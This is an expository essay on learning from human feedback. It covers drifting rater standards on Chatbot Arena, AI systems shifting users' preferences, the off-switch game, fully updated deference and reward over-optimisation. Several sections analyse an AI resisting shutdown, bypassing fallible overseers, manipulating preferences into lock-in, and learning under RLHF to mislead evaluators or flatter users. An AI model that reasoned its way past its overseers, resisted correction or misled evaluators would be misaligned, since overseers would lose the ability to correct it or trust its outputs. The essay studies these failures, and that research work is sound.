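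When visitors compared the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18). The share averaged 17.1%. Of all the votes, 92% were cast in 2024, and half went to pairs that were in use for about two months or less, so the long trend comes from many overlapping pairs. But fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose for every one of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

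Rankings were steadier. When visitors picked a winner, they chose the model with the better overall record about two thirds of the time. In 2024 the trend in that share was 0.00 points a month (standard error 0.13), while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. The first share was less stable in 2023. It fell by as much as 9 points in the early months, when there were few votes, and from December it stayed 4 to 6 points below its starting level.

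To see why the two kinds of verdict can come apart, add a bar c to the Bradley–Terry scores, so that

P(A accepted) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − c))

The clinic's reply A (new times) scores 1.5 and reply B (the phone number) scores 0.5. With c = 0, people accept A 82% of the time and B 62%. If c rises to 1, they accept A 62% of the time and B 38%. They still prefer A to B 73% of the time, because the scores have not changed.

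### Prompts, interface and voters

The votes could have become harsher for reasons other than higher standards. Chen and colleagues tested several of these reasons, and in every test they compared votes on a pair of models only with other votes on the same pair.

| Votes compared | Rise in "both are bad" (points a month) |
|---|---|
| All votes | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for the prompt's language and content | 1.63 |
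| Easy, single-message prompts in English | 1.30 |
| Models whose answers kept a steady length | 1.16 |
| Within periods between changes to the voting page | 1.03 |
| Same voter identifier, same pair | 2.30 |
| Each identifier's first recorded vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

Visitors may have asked harder questions as they learned what AI could do. The site's operators had a language model tag every prompt for features such as complexity and domain knowledge, using the same written criteria throughout. Adjusting for these tags hardly changed the trend. A company could also have changed the instructions or length limits around a fixed model, which would usually change how much it writes. The voting page had eleven major changes, but the share of "both are bad" votes jumped no more at those changes than at dates chosen for comparison.

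The rise also appears within individual voter identifiers, at 1.90 points a month among the 24,508 that the site recorded for at least a month. Sceptics replacing early enthusiasts therefore cannot fully explain it. Newcomers also arrived harsher, so practice on the site cannot fully explain it either. Seeing a strong model in one comparison did not make the next verdict harsher, which suggests that people adapt slowly.

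The identifiers come from network addresses, so one may stand for a whole office, and a regular voter on a new network looks like a newcomer. The log also contains no text, so nobody can check whether the same prompt and answers would now get a harsher verdict. The closest available test, which used prompts marked in the log as recurring often, found a rise of 1.61 points a month, but with a standard error of 0.96 this is compatible with no rise. The votes don't show whether people raised their standards or read more closely, or whether the cause was better AI or something else that grew steadily over those months. The data end in August 2024, so they don't show how standards have changed since.

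The evidence that the votes changed is therefore stronger than the evidence for why they changed. The cause matters less to a developer who wants to reuse old labels, because "acceptable" in 2023 and "acceptable" in 2024 are different measurements whether the prompts became harder or the voters stricter.

### Labels with a date

The models on Arena improved greatly between May 2023 and August 2024. A typical model from the end of that period would be expected to score about 78% against one from the start, counting a tie as half a win. Yet voters chose "both are bad" in 19.4% of all votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. A learning system that assumed a single standard behind these votes would infer that the answers had not improved.

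An assistant trained on undated labels would also give old standards too much weight. Suppose the clinic's staff once accepted replies that only gave the phone number, and now reject most of them. If the assistant trains on both years' labels without their dates, the lenient labels count as evidence that such replies are still acceptable. Collecting more labels from the lenient year would make the assistant more confident in a standard the staff have abandoned.

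A rising standard makes only some kinds of feedback valuable again. It doesn't affect the choice between A and B, and in this it resembles the winter mood that lowers patients' ratings of every message. But new labels do help the assistant decide whether to send either reply or pass the message to the receptionist. Because the same standard applies to every reply, people can measure it on a small set and apply the result to the rest.

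Chen and colleagues tested this idea with frozen references, which are unchanged models that people judge in the same period as the model of interest. Of eighteen frozen models with enough votes, seventeen showed a significant rise in "both are bad". For each model, the researchers estimated the month-by-month change from pairs that did not include it, then subtracted this from the model's own results. This correction reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19, though three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall.

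The clinic could do the same with saved replies. Suppose staff reject 10% of them in March and 18% in September, while the rejection rate for the assistant's new replies rises from 12% to 15%. Relative to the saved replies, the assistant has improved by 5 points, even though its own rejection rate rose by 3. With about 150 independent judgments in each period, an 8-point rise would be roughly twice its standard error. Measuring a rise of 1.71 points, Arena's monthly drift, with the same reliability would take about 4,000 judgments in each period, so a small clinic can correct for drift over a year but not over a month.

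The subtraction works only if the bar affects all replies about equally. This was roughly true on Arena, where the weakest and strongest thirds of pairs moved at similar rates. Chen and colleagues also point out that frozen models still receive new prompts, so saved prompts with saved answers would be a stricter reference. They recommend reporting the current verdicts alongside the corrected ones, because a developer should also want to know if users' needs have really risen.

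Comparisons are more stable than absolute labels, but they also vary. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the pairs within and across sessions. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answers 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. Some seemed to consider fewer features of the patients over time, while others just looked inconsistent. Keswani and colleagues argue that a learner should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue, but the choices alone do not reliably distinguish the two. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises a similar problem for language models. Labels may depend on how long annotators have been working and what they have just read, but standard training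 treats them as samples of one stable preference.

### What people learn, and what happens next

On Arena, more experienced users gave harsher verdicts, but in *Tailored to you* (2026), people who talked to a chatbot over several sessions came to see it as more competent and useful, whichever version they had. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted a language model to behave more like a friend or more like a formal tool, and had 2,028 British adults talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. At first, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the advantage was 4 points, because the friendly versions had lost appeal and the formal ones had gained it. Helpfulness ratings stayed stable.

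Developers therefore cannot assume that standards always rise, or apply the same correction to every kind of rating. The results differ possibly because Arena's visitors see many competing models, while people in these trials got used to one. Short tests can also mislead, since the first session, which most resembles the conditions under which developers collect preferences, overstated how engaging people would later find the friendly versions.

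People's stated preferences seem to change more slowly. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people returned two years after describing how AI should behave. The share who used language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%. Yet 92% agreed that their old description still reflected their preferences, and the 47% who edited it mostly made small changes. The only theme that became significantly more common was a wish for personalised guidance. However, it is easy to agree with one's own old statement, and in the experiment with swapped choices, most people failed to notice when they were shown the wrong choice as their own.

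People's judgments of a reply can also change because the facts do. If a clinic stops opening on Saturdays, a reply that offers a Saturday appointment becomes wrong even though nobody's standards have changed. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that a user's goals can also shift over months with age and circumstances, which breaks training methods that assume fixed preferences.

Sometimes a later judgment is better informed. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that prompts users to rate a chatbot conversation, then to rate it again after a related event such as a booking confirmation. In a two-week trial with eight people and 71 follow-ups, trust ratings changed, mostly downwards. Participants said they had checked the answers or looked at their options again. The study is tiny, but its design separates changes in users'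 standards from changes in what they know, which the date on a label cannot do. A system learning from feedback should adjust old labels for changed standards, but replace first impressions with what users found out later.

### When the system changes what people want

The learner may itself cause human standards to change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adapts the usual mathematical model of sequential decisions to include this. In the usual model, an action changes the state of the world and earns a reward from one fixed function. The paper adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Actions can change θ, and each θ has its own reward function, so a person may approve of something in one cognitive state that they would reject in another.

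In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob rates the first exposure −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later exposure +100. If doing nothing scores 0, three exposures earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximises the total of the ratings Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him whenever it plans three or more steps ahead. After that, his feedback is always positive and easy to predict.

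Judging everything by Bob's original preferences protects him only if he starts out as a sceptic. If he starts as a believer, the system's best policy is to keep him one, and to pull him back if he changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Retraining the preference model may not help, because Bob the believer will ask for more of the same. Planning over a shorter period removes some incentives to influence people but creates others. Clickbait, for instance, gets clicks immediately, and a system that plans only one step ahead ignores the trust it loses later.

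They compare eight possible objectives and find that each either rewards influence people might object to or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious allows a policy only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as inaction, which in Bob's case leaves only inaction. The examples are deliberately simple, so they prove that these failures are possible but don't show how common they are. The same equations could also describe a tutor who gives a reluctant pupil a taste for algebra. The reward functions don't specify which changes are legitimate, so somebody has to decide.

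Recent trials show that AI systems can change what people want from AI. In Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, people who had used the friendly versions were more interested in future AI companionship than those who had used the formal ones, by 5.8 points out of 100. A separate group that talked to a version only once showed no significant difference a month later.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 28-day trial, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day. The share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both). The researchers assigned topics at random, and interest in AI rose by 11.6 points among people assigned personal topics and 9.5 among those free to choose, but did not rise among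 those assigned impersonal ones. What people talked about therefore affected their stated preferences, but the trial did not record whom they actually turned to.

Influence can also fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a conversation with an AI system moved people's opinions by 12.9 points, of which 1.9 remained when researchers contacted them again in September 2026. However, a system that people use every day can influence them again before the earlier effect fades.

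None of these trials trained the system on the preferences it had changed. But in *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues found that training a model on people's preferences made it behave more like a friend. Training can thus encourage friend-like behaviour, and exposure to that behaviour can increase demand for AI companionship. No study here followed the same system and users from training to changed preferences and back to training.

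If such a loop operates, the learner's predictions will improve because people adapt to it, even if it learns nothing about their original preferences. Suppose again that the clinic's patients are evenly split between those who prefer brief replies and those who prefer detailed ones, and that the assistant, unable to tell them apart, sends everyone brief ones. After a year, 90% of patients choose the brief reply when asked. The assistant can now predict their answers 90% of the time instead of 50%, and each answer carries 0.47 bits instead of 1. The figures would be the same if it had learned its patients' tastes, but it still cannot tell which patients originally wanted detailed replies.

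To tell influence from understanding, a developer needs to know what people would have wanted without the system. Carroll and colleagues define influence as a departure from how those preferences would have developed. The clinic could estimate this by giving a random group of patients no AI replies for a year and then asking them the same question. If they still split evenly, the assistant probably changed the other patients' preferences. New patients would be a weaker comparison, because those who disliked brief replies may have left the clinic and newcomers may bring habits from similar assistants elsewhere. Arena's newcomers were already harsher on their first recorded vote.

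## Does a learner that knows what people want still defer to them?

A learner that can send messages or spend money on its own has to choose when to act and when to ask first. It defers when it lets its overseer decide even though it could act alone. One well-known proposal in AI safety is to make learners defer because they are unsure what people want. If that is their only reason, every judgment that teaches them what people want gives them less reason to defer.

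### An off switch as a source of information

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, could book Alice an expensive hotel, but it doesn't know what the booking would be worth to her and considers every value from −40 to 60 equally likely. Booking is worth 10 on average and doing nothing is worth 0, so with only those two options Rob should book. But Rob could also propose the booking and wait for her answer. There is a 60% chance that Alice would approve, and the booking would then be worth 30 to her on average. Otherwise she says no, and the result is worth 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is 8 more than booking at once.

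Rob and Alice are playing the off-switch game, which comes from *The Off-Switch Game* by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016). The learner is considering an action worth U to the overseer. It wants to do as well as possible for her, but only she knows U. It moves first, and the payoffs to both are the same:

| Learner's move | Overseer lets it proceed | Overseer switches it off |
|---|---|---|
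| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose the action and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Acting at once covers anything that bypasses the overseer, such as disabling the switch, so her choice makes no difference in the first row. The learner's incentive to defer is the expected value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here E means the average over the learner's beliefs, and π(U) is the probability that the overseer allows an action worth U.

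Suppose the overseer never errs, so she allows the action if U is zero or more and stops it otherwise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is then never negative, and that it is positive whenever the learner thinks the action could be either good or bad. This follows the same reasoning as the theorem that free information never hurts an ideal decision-maker. She stops the action only when it is bad, so a learner that wants what is best for her loses nothing by stopping. If the switch went off at random, as in a power cut, the learner would have no such reason to wait, because it would learn nothing about U from being stopped.

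The result changes when the learner is certain of U. Waiting for a flawless overseer then makes no difference to the expected outcome, so Δ is exactly zero. If there is any chance that she will choose wrongly, Δ is negative, and the learner expects to do better by acting without her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do, and it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

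### How quickly the reason to ask shrinks

Most learners fall between these two cases, and their incentive to defer can become tiny long before they are certain. In Neth's second version of the hotel example, Rob thinks the value lies between −10 and 90. Booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. The chance that Alice would dislike the hotel has fallen by a factor of four, from 40% to 10%, but the benefit of asking has fallen by a factor of sixteen, from 8 to 0.5. The benefit fell faster because Alice's expected loss from a hotel she dislikes is also smaller.

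The fall is steeper when the learner's belief is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. With a flawless overseer,

Δ = σφ(μ/σ) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. The table shows what happens if the learner's best estimate stays at μ = 1 while its uncertainty shrinks. The last column drops the assumption that the overseer is flawless and supposes that she gives the wrong verdict at random, equally often whatever the stakes.

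| Learner's uncertainty (σ) | Value of asking a flawless overseer (Δ) | Error rate above which asking does harm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 22% |
| 1 | 0.083 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.000002 | 0.0002% |

In the earlier problem of estimating one number from noisy labels, three labels reduce σ from 1 to 0.5, and twelve more reduce it to 0.25. Fifteen labels can therefore cut the value of asking by a factor of more than 40,000. Most human overseers are wrong at least 0.4% of the time, so by the third row a learner that trusts its own estimate would already act without asking them.

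Errors at a fixed rate are a harsh assumption, since people probably take more care over important decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also study an overseer who errs mainly when little is at stake. For a bell-curve belief they show that

Δ = σ² × (average slope of π) − |μ| × P(override)

The slope measures how much more likely the overseer is to allow an action as its value rises, and an override is any decision that goes against the learner's best guess. Learning shrinks σ², which shrinks the whole first term. The second term also shrinks, but only until the remaining overrides are the overseer's mistakes. Unless those mistakes disappear too, Δ eventually turns negative.

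A more general rule comes from Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, who allow any belief and any pattern of error. If acting is the learner's best alternative, asking pays when

P(bad) × P(she stops it | bad) × average loss > P(good) × P(she stops it | good) × average gain

In the clinic example, a good reply earned 1 point and a bad one lost 10, and the careful receptionist's verdicts were worth 30 points per hundred replies. Her careless colleague stops 3% of replies without reading them. Per hundred replies, he saves 1.5 points on bad ones and loses 2.85 on good ones, so the assistant would do better to bypass him. A learner that evaluates its overseers this way has good reason to ignore some of them.

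Asking also takes time. If each question subtracts 0.01 points, the learner in the table should ask when σ is 1 but not when it is 0.5. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that when messages carry a penalty, a learner with no uncertainty never defers, even to a flawless overseer. A deployed system that accepts shutdown would also give up all its future chances to learn or act. The original game leaves out this loss because it lasts only one round, as Freedman and Gleave point out in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the game.)

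Keeping the learner uncertain on purpose makes it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the learner produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but lowered the value it produced, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from. An assistant that never becomes confident about greetings will keep asking about them and will also choose them badly.

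### Listening without obeying

Neth explains that the theorem about free information is not enough to ensure that a learner defers to its overseers. The theorem holds even when overseers make mistakes, so it seems to guarantee that a learner will always seek their feedback. But deferring also requires the learner to commit to following their verdict, whereas a learner that only listens can still go ahead after being told "no".

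In his second hotel example, suppose Alice's answer is misleading 2% of the time, perhaps because Rob mishears her or because she is deceiving herself. Deferring is then worth about 39.7, less than the 40 from booking outright. The break-even error rate is about 1.2%. If Rob hears a "no", Bayes' rule gives an 84% chance that Alice would dislike the hotel. Rob's best choice is still to book, because Rob expects her to lose only 5 points if she dislikes the hotel and to gain 45 if she likes it. Her answer is therefore worth nothing to Rob, who would book either way, even though a "no" changes Rob's mind about what she probably wants.

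That may be acceptable for a hotel if Rob's initial beliefs were reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because it seemed to let developers avoid specifying people's preferences correctly in advance. Neth argues that with a fallible overseer, they must instead specify the learner's initial beliefs correctly, which may be just as hard. Lowering the overseer's error rate doesn't remove the problem, because a sufficiently confident learner will still refuse to defer at any rate above zero. He also questions whether real systems would meet the theorem's other conditions. A learner that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid information because it could be misleading, and exact Bayesian updating takes more computation than any large system can perform.

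Benavoli and colleagues tested how a learner's method of estimating preferences affects whether it defers. In each of 1,000 simulations, a learner saw 30 noisy preferences from a simulated person and then chose to act, do nothing or defer. Learners that kept a range of plausible preferences sometimes deferred, and the three ways of calculating that range gave similar results. A learner that kept only its best estimate never deferred. The researchers therefore warn against estimating preferences with a neural network that doesn't measure its own uncertainty, such as an ordinary preference model.

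The simulated learners calculated Δ explicitly. Neth notes that a language model does not obviously do this. Whether a coding agent waits for permission depends largely on its training and the software around it. The off-switch results show what uncertainty can and cannot justify for an ideal decision-maker, but they are weak evidence about how often any deployed system will defer.

### Fully updated deference

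In the original game, the overseer's decision about the switch is the learner's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a learner with other sources might prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, develops this possibility into an objection to the whole approach. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the objection's best-known advocate.

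Suppose a far more capable successor to the clinic's assistant runs the entire schedule. It believes the staff care most about one of three things: short waits, low costs, or patients seeing the same dentist each time. It starts cutting waits, and the manager reaches for the off switch. The system concludes that short waits were the wrong goal and that the other two are equally likely to be right.

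Each result gets a score from 0 to 100 on whichever goal is correct. If the system picks one of the two goals at random, it scores 100 or 0, an average of 50. A compromise schedule scores 50 either way. If the system shuts down, the staff pursue the goal they know is correct but score only 70 because they are less skilled at scheduling. Shutting down is the best of these options, so the system accepts correction even though it is the better scheduler.

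But the system could also avoid shutdown, watch the staff until it knows which goal they have, and then pursue that goal itself for a score close to 100. Even if it expects to pick the right goal only 75% of the time, its expected score is 75, which is still more than 70. A system that expects to learn later has a reason to resist shutdown even before it has learned anything, because shutdown would prevent it from using what it learns.

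Arbital argues against closing off this option by making the system believe that it can't find out what the staff want, because deference depends on the system believing that it can. The system accepts shutdown because it expects the staff to act on the correct goal, and if they do, anyone watching can learn that goal from their behaviour. If the system believed that nothing could ever settle what the correct goal is, it would pursue the best compromise between the possible goals, as if that had been its goal all along.

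The system's resistance to being shut down harms the staff only if it has settled on the wrong goal. If it discovers what they want and scores 95 for them, shutting it down would lose them 25 points. But suppose they care most about patient safety, which is not on its list of possible goals. When the manager tries to switch it off because the rushed schedule has become dangerous, the system treats this as evidence that the staff want low costs or familiar dentists. It will then learn as much as it can, choose between these two wrong goals, and resist anyone who objects.

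Russell and Yudkowsky argued over this point in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). (CHAI is Russell's research centre at Berkeley.) Russell objected that MIRI's example works only because the system starts by giving the true goal a probability of zero, which no sensible designer would allow. He said that if the system's final goal were only slightly wrong, people could still get 99.9% of what they wanted, far more than they could achieve unaided. He also argued that staying on to observe is an action that might do harm, so an uncertain system would ask permission for that too.

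Yudkowsky answered that a system stops asking when it no longer expects to gain worthwhile evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. He expects every learning rule that anyone can currently write down to end up far from what people value. Even a perfect rule would produce a system that needs no correction rather than one that accepts it. If the code were missing a single line, the system would refuse to let anyone restore it.

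The two agree on more than the exchange suggests. Arbital's entry also says that a system whose learning reliably ended at people's true values could safely be left to run. According to Astral Codex Ten, their disagreement depends on whether a learner can end up wrong in a way that nobody can correct. The argument about fully updated deference does not settle this, but it does show that uncertainty supports deference only while the learner still expects people to tell it something it could not learn better on its own. A learner will stop deferring whether it has reached the truth or become confident in a mistake, and its overseer may be unable to tell which has happened.

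### Certain of something false

A learner with some doubt left can recover from even a confident mistake after a few corrections. Suppose the clinic's assistant puts the odds at a million to one that a short answer about painkillers is better than a longer one, and estimates that the pharmacist presses the wrong button 1% of the time. If it treats her rejections of the short answer as independent, each one cuts the odds by a factor of 99, so three bring them down to about even.

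A learner that knows what people want may still have reason not to defer to them. If the assistant suspects that the person rejecting its answers has misread her instructions, three rejections count for little more than one. If its model can't represent what she cares about, which is whether the answer asks about other medicines, it can't learn this from any number of rejections. If it also estimates her error rate, it can attribute her corrections to her being less reliable than it thought, and each further correction then gives it reason to listen to her less.

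In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot that inferred a person's preferences from her orders obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best. With a correct model of her preferences, this was an improvement because the robot avoided her mistakes. When the model left out features that mattered to her, the robot could do worse than one that obeyed every order.

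They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys for an initial period, which is ten orders in their simulation. For each order, it then checks whether its model could have explained that order if it had been the first one it ever received. An order that no setting of the model's parameters can explain suggests that a feature is missing. If there are too many such orders, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing and just as well when none were.

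The test cannot catch every fault. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a learner that is uncertain about a number, θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and known only to the person. A safe action is worth 1 to her, and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50. But in 10% of cases a programming error has turned the minus sign into a plus, so the learner values the risky action at 2 or 54. It then takes the risky action whatever she orders, because it values that action above the safe one for both values of θ.

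The error and the bad value of θ coincide in 5% of cases, and the person loses 50 in each, for an average loss of 2.5. Her gains in the other cases average at most 1.45, so she would be better off without the learner. An off switch makes no difference if the learner decides whether to obey it. An order to shut down gives the learner evidence about θ, but the mistake is in a part of the formula that it treats as certain. The theorems in favour of deferring do not apply here because they assume that the learner has the beliefs a correct model would produce.

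Carey compares this with a learner that must shut down when ordered, whatever it believes. The person can then tell it to take the safe action and shut it down if it disobeys, which is worth 0.9 on average. The advantage disappears if the faulty learner can get around the switch. Some designs therefore don't rely on uncertainty. For instance, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes deference a separate objective that takes priority over the task.

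The learner calculates Δ from its own beliefs, so it sees the least reason to wait for a check when it is confident and wrong, which is when checking is worth most to people. Suppose the assistant values a certain kind of reply at 1 point, with σ = 0.25. It then calculates that a flawless check is worth 0.000002 points. If one such reply in twenty actually loses 10 points, the check saves an average of half a point per reply, more than 200,000 times the assistant's estimate.

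### Facts that only the overseer knows

Predicting what the overseer will say is the same as knowing what is good only if the overseer never errs. The careful receptionist now approves all the assistant's replies, although two in every hundred are bad. The assistant can predict her verdict perfectly without knowing which replies are bad. Waiting for a verdict it can predict with certainty has the same result as acting on the prediction, so Δ cannot be above zero. A learner can therefore lose its reason to ask by learning about its overseer, even if it has learned nothing more about what is good for patients. This matters most for learners whose training rewards approval itself.

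Conversely, a learner may know exactly what people want and still be unable to predict their answer, because they know something about the situation that it doesn't. Suppose the assistant wants to offer a patient an appointment tomorrow. The offer gains 1 point if the dentist is at work and loses 10 points if she is ill, which happens on 2% of days. The receptionist always knows whether the dentist will be at work. Making the offer without asking the receptionist is worth 0.78 points on average, and asking first is worth 0.98. The benefit of asking is 0.2 points on the first day and the same after a thousand days, because yesterday's answer doesn't help the assistant predict whether the dentist will be ill tomorrow. Asking would remain worthwhile as long as the receptionist was wrong less than about 17% of the time.

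Changing preferences also keep the learner uncertain, but they may give it very little reason to defer. In the earlier example of steady drift, σ settled at about 0.32 however many labels the learner collected. For an action with an estimated value of 1, asking is then worth only about 0.0001 points. Private facts can give the learner a much stronger reason to defer because they can turn a clearly good action into a clearly bad one.

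Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, extend the game to cases where each side knows something the other doesn't. In their main example, an assistant has code that will delete some files for a person. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy type, made for 1.0, or the modern type, made for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and both sides know the payoffs:

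| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

The assistant knows exactly what the person wants, and lacks only one fact about her computer. If it never asks, its best policy is to run legacy code and discard modern code, for an average of 0.5. If it always asks, they can average at most 1, because she doesn't know which type of code she is approving. The best policy, with an average of 1.75, is to run legacy code at once and ask only about modern code. She can then infer from being asked that the code is modern, so she approves it only on version 2.0.

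A learner that knows what people want may therefore still defer to them, but it may also sometimes bypass a perfectly rational person. Garber and colleagues prove two extreme cases: if the overseer knows everything relevant that the learner knows, the learner can always defer without loss, and if the learner knows everything relevant that the overseer knows, it never needs to defer. A system that defers because people have information it lacks could therefore defer less as it gains access to calendars, cameras and medical records, even if its understanding of human preferences stays the same. For example, once the clinic connects the assistant to the staff rota, the assistant no longer needs to ask whether the dentist is ill.

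Between the extremes, giving the overseer more information can make the learner defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the overseer can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the whole number, it asks about only one of the two types of code and runs the other without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. Being asked gives the overseer information, and what is most useful to tell her changes when she knows more.

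If the person and the assistant can tell each other everything relevant, developers can let either one make the final decision. If the person could tell the assistant her version number, the assistant could decide alone and earn 2 points on average. If the assistant could tell her the type of code, she could decide and they would also earn 2. So in this model, leaving the final decision to a person doesn't lower the score when the assistant can pass on everything relevant. This assumes that she never errs, that the time she spends doesn't count against the score, and that she can make full use of what the assistant tells her. When they can share only some of the relevant information, more communication can make the assistant defer less. Garber and colleagues construct games in which letting the assistant send one more kind of message changes it from always asking to almost never asking.

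## What if the learner is trained to win approval and can predict it?

The learner in the off-switch game tries to do what is best for its overseer, and treats her verdict as evidence of what that is. Developers train most deployed language models differently, by rewarding outputs that people approve of or that a preference model predicts they will approve of. If people approve of a harmful output, training makes the model more likely to produce it, just as it would with a helpful one.

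### Selection by predicted approval

This process can make approval useless as a check even if the learner isn't trying to please anyone. For example, of every 100 drafts the assistant writes for the clinic's harder messages, 60 are good and 40 are bad. The receptionist approves 54 of the good drafts and 10 of the bad ones, whose faults she can't see. When she rejects a draft, a colleague answers the patient instead.

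Now let the assistant write several drafts for each message and predict her verdict on each. It shows her one draft, chosen at random from those she would approve, or from all of them if she would approve none. If its predictions are perfect and the drafts vary independently, the results are:

| Drafts per message | Approval rate | Share of shown drafts that are good | Likelihood ratio of an approval | Bad drafts sent, per 100 messages |
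|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 60% | 3.6 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 87% | 76% | 1.7 | 13.6 |
| 4 | 98% | 83% | 1.1 | 15.4 |
| 8 | almost 100% | 84% | 1.0 | 15.6 |

The selection improves the drafts the receptionist sees by removing the bad ones she would have caught, but it doesn't remove the ones she would have missed. Her approval used to multiply the odds that a draft was good by 3.6, and now it leaves them unchanged, although she reads as carefully as before. More bad drafts also reach patients, because her colleagues no longer answer the 36 messages in 100 whose drafts she used to reject. Patients are worse off unless her colleagues got more than about 16% of those answers wrong.

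The assistant in this example treats all drafts the receptionist would approve as equally good, whereas a preference model ranks them. Suppose a patient asks whether she can combine two medicines. A good reply refers her to the pharmacist, and the receptionist approves such replies 80% of the time. The receptionist approves confident but wrong replies 95% of the time because she can't check them, so between these two kinds of reply, her approval is evidence that a reply is wrong. A learner that maximises predicted approval will write the confident reply every time, which raises approval from 80% to 95% but replaces good replies with wrong ones.

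### Over-optimisation

A simulated overseer makes this kind of failure easier to measure. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of people, because measuring small effects reliably would have taken too many human labels. They trained smaller preference models on its judgments, then optimised a learner against those models, both by reinforcement learning and by picking the highest-scoring of many responses. With either method, optimising too far lowered the score that the gold-standard model gave the responses.

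For reinforcement learning, the gain in the gold score followed

gain = d(α − β ln d)

where d is the square root of the learner's drift from its starting model, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at ln d = α/β − 1. The whole gain has gone by the time ln d = α/β, so whatever the constants are, the learner is back where it started once its drift is about 7.4 times the best amount. With α = 2 and β = 1, the peak comes at 7.4 nats of drift and the gain is zero at 55. A developer who watches only the preference model's score gets no warning, since that score can keep rising throughout.

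More labels should postpone the peak by making the preference model more accurate. Under this formula, if extra comparisons raised α/β by 0.5, the best amount of drift would be 2.7 times as large. But Aouad and colleagues note that Gao and colleagues could not describe the effect of data size as cleanly as that of model size. The most useful extra labels are probably judgments of the optimised learner's current outputs, because the preference model's errors have accumulated there.

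Developers can also over-optimise without a separate preference model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score and found that the same curve described direct preference optimisation and similar methods. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

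Gao and colleagues' experiment treated the gold model's scores as correct by definition, so it measured only the gap between a preference model and its overseer, which more labels can narrow. There is also a gap between the overseer's judgment and what is actually good. More labels from the same overseer don't narrow it, because the overseer's blind spots affect all of them.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) studied this gap in question answering and programming. Training on an imperfect reward taught the model to exploit evaluators' weaknesses and persuade them even when it was wrong. This raised the probability that people would approve a bad answer, which is one of the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio.

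For comparison, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model only for correct answers, or for programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. In question answering, this training did not improve the model's explanations, which left many evaluators unsure. Evaluators could therefore approve persuasive errors and also miss a real improvement.

### Ratings in a deployed product

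OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which flattered users and endorsed their angry impulses, had a similar problem outside the laboratory. OpenAI had good reason to train on users' ratings, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But ratings that identify failures well may still be a poor way to choose between answers that users like.

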